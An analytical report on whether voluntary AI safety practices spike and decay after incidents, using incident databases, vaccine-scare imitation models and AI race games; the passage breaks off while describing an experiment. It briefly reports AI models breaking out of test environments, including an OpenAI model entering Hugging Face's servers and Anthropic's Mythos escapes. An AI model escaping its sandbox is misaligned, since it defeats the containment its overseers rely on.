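# How voluntary AI safety practices change after incidents

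## Voluntary safety practices, incidents and perceived risk

Companies that build advanced AI models take many safety measures that no law requires. They test models for dangerous abilities before selling them, monitor how customers use them, let outsiders look for faults, and occasionally stop work altogether. Such a measure counts as a voluntary safety practice if the developer gives up money, time or market position to take it. Nothing outside the company enforces the practice, so the company can drop it as freely as it adopted it. One suspicion is that developers tighten these practices after a frightening event and relax them as the fear fades. People have long made the same complaint about vaccination, flood insurance and nuclear plants.

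An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or acted outside its limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a robotaxi straying into an opposing lane that happens to be empty. Precaution is how much time, money or effort someone (a developer, a parent, a homeowner) chooses to put into protection at a given time.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. Incident reporting is one of those parts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California required AI-specific incident reports, with New York to follow in 2027. The two American laws apply to a handful of developers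 and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. Elsewhere, when voluntary practice falls short, an ordinary lawsuit is a more likely backstop than action by a regulator or insurer.

### What developers do and what it costs them

| Practice | What the developer does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Staff try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a finished model, such as help with a biological weapon | Staff and computing time, and delay while rivals release |
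| Monitoring | Software and human reviewers scan customers' requests, or the model's own actions, for signs of abuse or malfunction | Computing cost on every request, reviewers' wages, customers who dislike scrutiny |
| Outside review | Independent testers get access to the model or to internal evidence | Secrecy, and some control over what becomes public |
| Frontier safety framework | The company publishes a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies | Little at first; more when a model reaches a threshold and critics can quote the text |
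| Limits on products | The model refuses some requests, or the company bars minors or withholds a feature | Users and revenue, including users with harmless purposes |
| Training pause | The company stops some or all training of its most capable models for a time, as OpenAI did in 2026 | Idle chips and staff, and ground lost to rivals that keep training |

For a leading developer, the delay is probably a greater burden than the wages. The delay also tempts companies to free-ride, benefiting from others' precautions or the industry's good name without taking precautions themselves. A safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, can draw on several of these practices. Its main burden is the risk that the argument fails and the activity has to wait.

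Each voluntary precaution has a trigger, which may be an incident, a measured capability, a date or a rival's action. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 in response to test results rather than an attack. The companies' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Actual risk, perceived risk and attention

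Actual risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Perceived risk is how likely and how severe decision-makers believe a future incident to be. Public attention is a cruder measure, based on how many articles, searches and conversations a subject draws in a given month. Decision-makers take precautions according to perceived risk, so actual risk affects their choices only to the extent that they can see it.

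Incident counts seem to offer a way to track perceived risk. The AI Incident Database, a public archive launched in 2020, collects press reports of harms and near harms involving AI. It recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55% in one year, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that searches news in several languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

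Neither series measures danger. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes at least three factors, which one can write as

N = r × E × h

where N is the number of recorded incidents, r the share of harmful events that reach the record, E the amount of use (exposure) and h the number of harmful events per unit of use. If use triples while each use becomes half as dangerous, N still rises by half. N also rises if journalists simply become more interested.

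Editors affect r as well. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading the 148 entries that the database gained between May and July 2026 as a measure of how often harm occurred. Manipulated election videos in Kosovo had prompted a search of older local coverage, which added a cluster of Kosovo cases to the archive at once. By mid-November entry numbers had reached 1828, about 210 higher than at the July cutoff, and part of that increase may also be old cases.

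Incidents vary widely in salience, or how much they stand out. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 4,743 reports for 962 incidents in the database, an average of about five each, but the range ran from one report to 58. Since the editors began logging responses in 2023, developers or deployers have formally responded to only 5.8% of new incidents. On the OECD's monitor, incidents get more coverage than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news, so each incident may matter less even as the count rises. Some harms rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of emotional dependency, which builds up slowly.

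Self-driving cars offer a way to check whether press-based incident counts track actual collisions, because California requires every company testing them to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those filings with the press-based entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement), and shifting one by up to six months did not produce a good match, so news coverage was a poor guide to how often the cars crashed. The monthly number of press-based incidents was roughly flat. The number per million miles driven declined slightly, but the decline was weak enough to be due to chance.

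The news-based record did show short-lived alarm after two fatal crashes. Entries jumped after a Tesla owner died in a crash with the car's Autopilot engaged in 2016, and again after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both times, they returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. The data are sparse, with 75 incidents in over ten years and no entries in 57% of months, and a series based on press reports cannot distinguish fewer failures from less reporting.

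Polls come closer to measuring perceived risk, at least among the public. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that closed on 20 September 2026. It found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, and 55% thought slowing its development would be a good thing. A three-point change between polls of about that size could easily be sampling noise, so the level is a firmer finding than the change. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) found that 64% held that view. But a small number of executives and researchers decide how cautious a developer is, and no monthly poll tracks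 them.

### Warning shots

People who fear an AI catastrophe use the term "warning shot" for a smaller disaster, or a near miss, that alerts others in time to prevent the larger one. Political scientists use an older term, "focusing event", for the general phenomenon, and associate it with the work of Thomas Birkland. People disagree about whether AI will cause such events and whether anyone would heed them.

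In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during a test of its hacking ability, had broken out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 3 August the leaders of a subcommittee in the US House of Representatives called on OpenAI's chief executive to brief them, and fifteen state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from that month, starts from the puzzle that comparable events had drawn little reaction. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful hacking operations, and Washington's main response was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Over the following winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government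 agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic described escapes by its Mythos model in a 244-page technical document that few people opened.

According to the essay, who reports an incident matters as much as what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves stressed that the summer's incidents were serious, whereas lesser-known security firms had publicised the Mexican case. This explanation is plausible, but a handful of cases cannot establish it. The Hugging Face break-in was also a different kind of incident, because OpenAI's model found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and the essay acknowledges that this may explain part of the reaction. Nine months of earlier cases may also have made officials more willing to take the next one seriously.

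Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, would give that kind of readiness the most weight. Elmore argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that an event works as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. A reader's comment beneath the essay quotes a related remark by the writer Gwern, made after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023. Gwern called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", which means that people can disagree about whether the same incident is a cause for alarm or a minor bug.

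According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an event has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected to provoke an effective response. People also have to attribute it to AI and turn against AI development because of it, and a workable policy has to be ready. An event's visceral impact can differ from its technical severity. Hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015, but this made little lasting impression abroad. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues at petrol stations and prompted the White House to get involved. Even enormous harm does not guarantee a response. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million excess deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic. The essay concludes that there may well be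 no effective AI warning shot.

Much of this pessimism depends on what counts as working. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets the bar at an event after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development, and very few disasters in any field would meet a comparable bar. A developer that adds a monitoring system after a scare has responded, even if no legislature has. The company should also be less confused about causes than outsiders are, because it has its own logs. The sceptics' point about habituation does apply to companies, since staff who have seen many harmless escapes may take the next one less seriously.

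Someone also has to be able to respond. Abraham and colleagues note that Uber suspended its whole self-driving programme immediately after the 2018 death. But nobody could recall the deepfake tools that users had copied thousands of times, and the researchers' estimate of deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data.

### Three patterns to look for

Precaution can follow a spike-and-decay pattern, jumping after an incident and then falling back if no new incident follows. The half-life is the time the increase takes to fall by half. With a half-life of six months, a quarter of the increase is left after a year.

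In a ratchet, an incident raises the level of precaution and it stays raised. The research group AI Impacts includes the oil spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound in its catalogue of past warning signs, along with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers. In that case a law kept the precaution in place, and a voluntary practice would need something else to sustain it.

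Voluntary safety practices may also change for reasons largely unrelated to incidents. Companies can become more or less cautious when a competitor acts, a law takes effect, the political climate changes, or a test shows that a model has crossed some threshold.

A simple fraction separates the first two. Let P₀ be the level of precaution before the incident, P₁ the peak after it and P₂ the level some months later. Then

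retained share = (P₂ − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀)

A value near 0 means that a spike in precaution has decayed, and a value near 1 means that the increase has lasted (a ratchet). Precaution is seldom easy to quantify, so in practice the value is based on measures such as days of testing, the share of traffic that a monitor covers, or whether a ban is still in force.

Calculating the fraction requires the date of the incident and, preferably, the date the people in charge learned of it, because a measure that began before they knew of the incident cannot be a reaction to it. The two dates can be far apart. The attorneys general, for example, cited reports of "red flags" inside OpenAI before the July break-in. The calculation also requires the date and size of the response, and a later check on it. If the self-driving record is any guide, that check should come at least six months later, which for the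 disclosures of July 2026 means the end of January 2027.

The hardest thing to establish is what else was happening around the time of an incident. AI Impacts notes that public concern about climate change rose soon after the Alaskan spill, apparently for unrelated reasons. Between the Hugging Face disclosure and the September poll, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of human extinction, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. It can also be unclear what a company is reacting to. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found three similar break-outs, which could be classed as a reaction to an incident or to a rival.

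Frequent incidents can make temporary increases in precaution look like a ratchet, in which precaution rises and stays high. Suppose each alarm adds the same amount of precaution, each increase decays with a half-life of six months, and a new alarm arrives every three months. Once the pattern settles, precaution never falls below about 2.4 times a single increase, even though every increase is decaying. The decay would become apparent only during a period without alarms. A fall in precaution is not necessarily a sign of complacency, because a company that has fixed the fault may have good reason to lift an emergency measure.

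### Words and conduct

A company's documents and its practices can change independently of each other. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It matched them by type of risk, so a match shows only that the filing disclosed the relevant risk, not that it described the incident well. The sample excludes private companies, which make no such filings, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

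AI developers may have disclosed less without changing their practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers reveal about their models, rose from an average of 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In discussing gaps in published safety benchmarks, Stanford HAI cautions that developers run internal tests they rarely report in comparable form. Among businesses in general, responsible-AI policies appear to have spread faster than the practices themselves. The share of businesses with no such policy dropped from 24% to 11% in a year, while average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. At level 2, a firm is still working the practices into its organisation.

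Better evidence of conduct than a company's statements comes from events that outsiders can observe, such as the removal of a feature, a training run with start and end dates, or a test whose results were published by someone given access. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic text and praise for Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the content, suspended the chatbot's text replies for a time and issued a statement. Users could see the suspension begin and end. Measuring decay would also require knowing how strict the filters were six months later, which neither the suspension nor the statement shows.

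## Vaccination scares and the feedback between risk and precaution

Health authorities in England and Wales record each year how many children complete their vaccinations and how many people catch the diseases the vaccines target. AI safety has no comparable long-running data on both precaution and danger. Twice since 1970, vaccination coverage in England and Wales fell after alarming news reports about a vaccine and then took years to recover. Researchers have used both episodes to test the feedback model, in which risk raises precaution, precaution lowers risk, and lower risk then weakens precaution.

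The idea comes from economic epidemiology, a field that took shape in the early 1990s, when researchers studying HIV began to treat infection rates as partly the result of people's own choices. Its central idea is that demand for protection rises and falls with prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time. Parents who see measles around them want the vaccine, while parents who have never seen a case may think more about side effects. Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, because a disease stops spreading when too few people are susceptible. This herd immunity makes free-riding possible. In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) point out that once enough other people are immune, a parent who considers only their own child has a reason to refuse a vaccine that carries almost any risk.

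### The imitation equation

Much of the later work uses a model in which parents copy one another. Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, set it out step by step. It begins with the usual equations for an infection:

dS/dt = μ(1 − x) − βSI − μS

dI/dt = βSI − γI − μI

S and I are the shares of the population who are susceptible and infected, and everyone else is immune. People are born and die at the same rate μ, so the population stays the same size. Parents vaccinate a share x of newborns, who become immune at once, and the rest are susceptible. New infections occur at rate βSI, which depends on how easily the disease spreads (β) and how often susceptible people meet infected ones. Infected people recover at rate γ.

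The share x changes as parents compare notes. Vaccinating has a perceived cost, r_v, which is the harm a parent expects from the vaccine. Not vaccinating has a perceived cost of r_n × m × I, where r_n is the harm expected from the disease and m converts current prevalence into a perceived chance of catching it. Parents meet at random. When one meets another who has made the opposite choice and faces a lower expected cost, they switch with a probability proportional to the difference. Dividing through by r_v gives

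dx/dt = kx(1 − x)(wI − 1)

The product x(1 − x) measures how often a parent who vaccinates meets one who does not. It is largest when the two groups are equal in size and zero when everyone makes the same choice, because there is then no other choice to copy. The speed of imitation, k, combines how often parents compare choices with how readily they switch. The sensitivity to infection, w, equals m × r_n / r_v, so it is high when people fear the disease much more than the vaccine.

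The sign of the bracket determines whether coverage rises or falls. If w is 10,000, coverage rises while more than one person in 10,000 is infected and falls when fewer are. A vaccine scare raises r_v, the perceived risk of the vaccine. Doubling r_v halves w, so infection must be twice as common before parents turn in favour of vaccinating. When x falls, it is because fewer new parents choose to vaccinate; children who are already immune stay immune.

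### Why voluntary uptake stops short

Epidemiologists write R₀ for the number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. A disease dies out if coverage stays above 1 − 1/R₀. Suppose coverage does climb past that level and the disease disappears. I is now zero and the bracket equals −1, so coverage starts to fall, because parents see some risk from the vaccine and none from the disease. Eventually coverage drops below the critical level, and the next traveller who brings the infection back can start an outbreak. Setting all three rates of change to zero gives the balance point, where prevalence is 1/w and coverage is

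x* = 1 − 1/R₀ − (γ + μ)/(μw)

The last term is the shortfall in coverage. Eliminating a disease about as contagious as measles, with an R₀ of 15, requires 93% coverage. If the illness lasts 10 days, people live 75 years, and parents start to favour the vaccine once one person in 27,400 is infected, coverage settles at about 83%, ten percentage points short. Doubling the perceived risk of the vaccine doubles the shortfall.

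The shortfall never quite reaches zero, however deadly the disease. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* notes that the argument should hold in principle even for smallpox, since the risk of infection falls towards zero as coverage rises while the risk from the vaccine stays the same. But the shortfall can be too small to matter when w is very large, as it is for Ebola, which kills a very large share of those who catch it. Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination*, calculated that self-interested people would get vaccinated at a rate negligibly below the herd immunity level, and concluded that voluntary programmes could eradicate Ebola if accompanied by focused public education.

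The problem remains when parents are assumed to be less calculating. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* presents a model that includes cognitive biases, and voluntary coverage in it did not reach herd immunity at any setting tested.

A motive that does not depend on prevalence can remove it. d’Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2012), in *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices*, added a second influence on parents, the public health system, which recommends vaccination whether or not anyone is ill. In the notation used here, the equation becomes

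dx/dt = kx(1 − x)(wI − 1) + h(1 − x)

where h is the strength of the public effort. With no disease at all, coverage now settles at h/k (or at 100%, if h exceeds k) and no longer slides towards zero. If h/k is above 1 − 1/R₀, the disease cannot return. A steady public effort also damps the swings that imitation would otherwise cause.

D'Onofrio and colleagues built their model with Italy in mind. In 1996 Italian coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine averaged 56%, and ranged from 25% to 80% between regions. It reached 77% in 2003 and 90% in 2008, although the vaccine remained voluntary. Imitation alone does not easily produce such a rise. But the evidence for the model is thin. The researchers had too few data to fit the behavioural parameters properly, and they assumed that the 1996 and 2008 figures were both equilibria. Italy had also made the vaccine free, merged it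 into a single childhood schedule and paid for a national school campaign, and h includes the effects of these measures as well as the effect of information.

### Testing the model on two scares

In 1974, alarming media reports appeared about the whole-cell pertussis vaccine, which is made from entire killed whooping cough bacteria. A scare over the MMR vaccine followed in 1998, after researchers published a supposed link with autism. Both scares were widely reported in the national news, yet vaccination coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, suspected that the decline was slow because refusal had to spread from parent to parent.

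Coverage might simply follow a fear that rises and fades by itself, so they tested whether imitation and feedback from disease were both necessary to explain the figures. They compared four models: one with both, one with imitation only, one with feedback only, and one with neither. Combining each model with five possible curves for perceived vaccine risk, which ranged from a sudden jump and steady decline to a gradual rise, a plateau and a gradual fall, gave 20 candidates. They ranked these by the AICc, a statistical score that improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with each adjustable parameter. They ran the comparison once with recorded case numbers and once with cases generated by the infection equations.

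| | Whole-cell pertussis | MMR |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1971–1988 | 1995–2009 |
| Estimated jump in perceived vaccine risk | 27-fold (95% interval 19 to 35) | 3.9-fold (3.1 to 4.6) |
| Last year of data needed before forecasts became good | 1978 | 2005 |
| Last year forecast | 1988 | 2009 |

The model with both mechanisms usually scored best, and models with only one did badly. With feedback but no imitation, for example, simulated parents reacted to every small change in case numbers, and coverage became far more jagged than in reality. But the model with neither mechanism scored best in three of the four comparisons when it had the most flexible risk curve, which has five adjustable parameters. Bauch and Bhattacharyya reply that a curve with enough free parameters can fit anything, and that nobody has independently explained why fear should follow that particular shape. This is reasonable,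 but it means that goodness of fit alone cannot show that falling disease weakens precaution.

The forecasts are better evidence. The model could not predict what came next from pertussis data up to 1977. Once data from 1978, the year of the first large outbreak, were added, it forecast coverage and cases fairly well for the following ten years, even though the figures did not yet show whether coverage had stopped falling. Two later outbreaks, between 1982 and 1987, were each followed by a small surge in vaccination. The model predicted both surges, though it put the first a year early and made both too large. A fear that simply faded would not explain surges at those times.

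The MMR forecasts are much less impressive. They became accurate only in 2005, when coverage was already clearly recovering, and they covered only four years. Measles stayed rare for most of the scare, so case numbers depended heavily on chance, and the model's equations, which track smooth averages, were poorly suited to them. In both scares, the researchers inferred the jump in perceived risk from the coverage figures rather than measuring it with a survey. The model also cannot predict when a scare will begin, because it does not include the news that starts one.

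Recovery can be slow even after the fear has gone. Pertussis coverage in England and Wales was 30% in 1978 and did not reach 91% until 1992 (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025, *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs*). Bauch and Earn had already found that restoring the old level is hard even if perceived vaccine risk drops a great deal. Fu and colleagues attribute this to hysteresis, meaning that coverage depends on its own history as well as on present conditions. In their simulations, the same perceived cost of vaccination could support either high or low coverage. Once coverage had collapsed, it recovered only when the perceived cost fell well below the level at which the collapse began. High coverage was noticeably more fragile when 2% of people had a fixed dislike of vaccines. Fu and colleagues did not fit this model to the pertussis figures, so hysteresis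 is only a possible explanation for the slow recovery.

### How a steady balance turns into waves

The balance point in the imitation model is not always stable. Chang and colleagues note that coverage and disease settle down when imitation is slow and people react weakly to prevalence (low k and w), but that increasing either can make both swing indefinitely. Late information has a similar effect. People see last month's outbreak, take precautions when it is already shrinking, and drop them when they hear that cases are low, just as cases start to grow again.

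A very simple equation shows why delay and quick reaction matter together. Let y be the gap between current precaution and its balance level, b the strength with which people correct the gap, and T the age of their information:

dy/dt = −b × y(t − T)

The gap shrinks to zero if b × T, the correction rate times the age of the information, is below π/2 (about 1.57). Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last. If people correct at a rate of 0.1 a day, the gap still closes when their information is 15 days old. At twice that rate, their information has to be less than 8 days old.

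Burridge and Gnacik (2021), in *Public efforts to reduce disease transmission implied from a spatial game*, calculated the critical delay for a fuller model with parameters resembling COVID-19 in England. People in this model can cut transmission by distancing or wearing masks, and they copy their neighbours as well as responding to reported infections. In one worked case the critical delay was 12.9 days. When information was 10 days old, the early swings died away and infections levelled off, but when it was 15 days old, waves of infection and precaution kept recurring. If people reacted only weakly to infections, infections still levelled off with delays of up to about a month. Burridge and Gnacik suggest that authorities relying on voluntary cooperation should publish infection rates promptly and clearly, but caution that real behaviour is more complex than their idealised model.

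People's precautions can also cause waves of infection by themselves only if they are strong enough to stop an outbreak. *Societal self-regulation induces complex infection dynamics and chaos* (Wagner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) examines a disease with an R₀ of 5, for which people must be able to cut transmission by more than 80%. Weaker precautions only lower the level at which infections settle. The combined burden of illness and precautions was smallest when people did just enough to break a wave, but waves could become irregular and hard to forecast under the same conditions. The researchers found signs in COVID-19 data that societies had behaved this way.

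*Erratic Flu Vaccination Emerges from Short-Sighted Behavior in Contact Networks* (Cornforth, Reluga and colleagues, 2011) models people who decide each year whether to get a flu vaccine based only on the previous season. A bad season led to high uptake, which led to a mild season and then low uptake. The swings shrank when the simulated people weighed several past seasons. Actual flu vaccination is steadier than the short-memory version predicts, so real people may remember more than one winter or have habits that the model leaves out.

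### When fear fades before the danger does

In the imitation model, people relax because the disease has become rare, which is a fairly sensible response. They may also relax while it is still common. In early 2020 a few dozen reported COVID-19 cases were enough to keep Europeans at home, and before the end of the year it took far more. Heinlein and De Domenico (2023), in *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic*, represented this with a weight on case numbers that shrinks over time:

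dp/dt = f × c(t) × (1 − p) / (t + 1)^q − gp

Here p is the share of people taking precautions, c(t) the number of reported cases on day t, f the initial sensitivity to cases and g the rate at which people give up precautions. The exponent q sets how quickly people get used to the case numbers. With q equal to 1, the same case count has a hundredth of the influence on day 99 that it has on day 0. This influence halves by day 1, again by day 3, and again by day 7, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before.

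Heinlein and De Domenico fitted the equation to Google's records of visits to shops and recreation sites in nine European countries from March to December 2020. It reproduced the first fall in movement almost exactly and the second in outline, despite large differences between countries. The fit does not prove that fear was fading, because governments ordered much of the reduction and the equation has no term for their rules. For instance, it did not reproduce the further drop after Germany tightened its restrictions on 16 December. Heinlein and De Domenico also acknowledge that growing weariness with the burden of precautions would produce similar results. The weight depends only on the number of days since 1 March 2020, so in the model no new event, however frightening, can restore people's sensitivity.

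Fading awareness can itself cause repeated outbreaks. Juher, Rojas and Saldaña (2020), in *Robustness of behaviourally-induced oscillations in epidemic models*, simulated people who become alert through contact with infected or alert neighbours, then grow less careful, and finally forget. As the rate at which people alerted one another rose from a very low level, the population switched abruptly from steady infection to large recurring epidemics. Heinlein and De Domenico also obtained several waves when they combined their equation with a model of infection, but they did not test the combined model against data.

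Precaution need not decay in every such model. Plank, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic*, assumed that people adopt a protective habit after seeing it in two others, not just one. In the absence of disease, the share B with the habit changes in proportion to

τB²(1 − B) − B

where τ is the rate of adoption relative to the rate of giving up. If τ is below 4, the habit dies out once the disease has gone. Above 4, it can sustain itself. With τ equal to 5, an outbreak that lifts the share above about 28% sets off a climb to 72%, where it stays after the disease has disappeared. This is a ratchet, and it comes from the habit being visible and common rather than from any lasting fear. Plank and colleagues were exploring what the mathematics allows and did not fit the model to an outbreak.

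### Many small actors and few real tests

Researchers have compared few of these models with records of what people did. Heinlein and De Domenico describe the TELL ME project, whose simulated behaviour looked realistic to experts but differed starkly from survey results. Case numbers are a weak check on a model of behaviour, because they also depend on testing, the season and immunity. The vaccine-scare study shows that several explanations can fit the same coverage curve.

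The equations also assume a very large number of small actors. One family's refusal hardly changes anyone else's chance of falling ill, so the model can treat prevalence as given when parents choose, and random differences between families cancel out. This assumption doesn't hold for a handful of AI developers, because a single company's precautions can noticeably change the risk for everyone. Parents also have visible cases to react to. Whooping cough caused thousands of cases in a fairly regular pattern in the late 1970s, which is probably why the pertussis forecasts worked. During the MMR scare, measles cases were few and erratic, and the model forecast well only after vaccination coverage had started to recover. Serious incidents in most industries are even rarer than those measles cases.

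## The feedback model applied to AI developers

The vaccination models follow millions of parents, but a much smaller model can show how long a single AI developer might keep up a costly precaution after an incident. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured any of its numbers in a real company.

### How long one alarm lasts

Let R stand for the developer's perceived risk. Each incident adds 1 to R, which then halves every six months, so t months after a single incident

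R(t) = 2^(−t/6)

Suppose the developer can delay each new model for extra testing. This precaution is worthwhile when the loss the developer expects to avoid exceeds the cost of the delay. The relative cost, c, is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert when R equals 1, so the precaution is worthwhile when R exceeds c.

If c is 0.25, precaution lasts 12 months, or two half-lives. If c is 0.5, it lasts 6 months. In general,

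duration in months = 6 × log₂(R₀ / c)

where R₀ is perceived risk immediately after the incident. Doubling the cost always takes six months off. For one incident to sustain a precaution for three years, the relative cost would have to be below about 0.016. Cheap measures should therefore outlast expensive ones that a company adopts after the same scare.

Suppose a second incident happens in month 6, with c back at 0.25. R has fallen to 0.5 by then, and the new incident raises it to 1.5. R then takes about 15.5 months to fall to 0.25, so precaution lasts until about month 21.5.

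If incidents recur every T months, perceived risk just before each one settles at x / (1 − x), where x = 2^(−T/6) is the share of R that remains after T months. This level is above 0.25 when x is above one fifth, so incidents less than about 14 months apart eventually keep precaution on permanently. With a gap of 13 months, precaution lapses for a month before the second incident and never again.

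The discussion so far has assumed that incidents happen whether or not the developer is careful. In the feedback model, precautions prevent some of them. If precautions prevent all incidents, and incidents otherwise happen at random every six months on average, the developer is careful for 12 to 14 months after each incident, relaxes, and has another about six months later. It takes precautions a little over two thirds of the time, and every incident happens during a lapse.

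The result depends heavily on which incidents count. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that the 362 AI incidents recorded in 2025 are a severe underestimate. If each recorded incident had added 1 to a developer's perceived risk, R would have settled at about 260, and no ordinary precaution would ever lapse. The model therefore makes sense only for the few incidents that alarm the people in charge.

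Some incidents may reduce perceived risk, as when harmless escapes make staff less wary of the next one. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers face the same organisational drift that preceded the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They add that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. But they chose three cases that all ended in disaster, so their comparison cannot show how often such drift ends harmlessly.

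### Where the comparison with vaccination breaks down

Unlike parents, the leading AI developers are few enough to watch each other closely. When one releases a model or drops a safeguard, the others may change their own plans within weeks.

Parents weigh a danger to their own child, but much of the harm from an AI incident falls on outsiders, such as victims of hacking or fraud. A developer that bears a quarter of the harm faces a relative cost four times as high as if it bore all of it. In the illustrative model, if the relative cost is 0.0625 when the developer bears all the harm, bearing a quarter of it shortens the precaution from 24 months to 12.

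Competition can still encourage safety when a company suffers from the harm its products cause. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Because such mistakes cost an agency money, a safer chatbot gives it an advantage over the others. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, since it captures only part of the value that its safety work creates. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophes.

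AI development has no equivalent of herd immunity, because careful developers do not make a careless one safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that share a single risk of catastrophe while they develop AI systems that surpass human experts. If all three race, each uses half of its computing power for capabilities research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts this research almost to zero, its rivals reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three cut back equally, the probability falls to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

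The hazard also grows with capability. The measles virus is about as contagious as it was fifty years ago, so past outbreaks are a fair guide to future ones, but a developer that learns from incidents judges its next model by what happened with weaker ones. In Gan's model of an 18-month race, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only the last 3 months. In the illustrative model, perceived risk falls to a quarter of its peak 12 months after an incident. If the actual hazard doubles every year, it is twice as high by then, leaving an eightfold gap between the two.

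### An experiment with racing players

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a game designed as a simplified AI race, which provides a little evidence on how people behave when speed is rewarded and rivals are watching. In each round, a company develops its technology either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster and avoids the cost of safety work, but it risks a setback that wipes out the company's earnings. Companies tend to copy whoever is doing better, like the parents in the imitation equation.

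Han and colleagues found that companies face a dilemma when the race is short and the final prize is large. If unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development, the companies are better off all being safe when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safe strategies only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the companies would gain from safety, but imitation leads them all to be unsafe. Below 33%, they are better off all being unsafe, but this calculation counts only their own payoffs.

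Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Players competed in pairs, each running a company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

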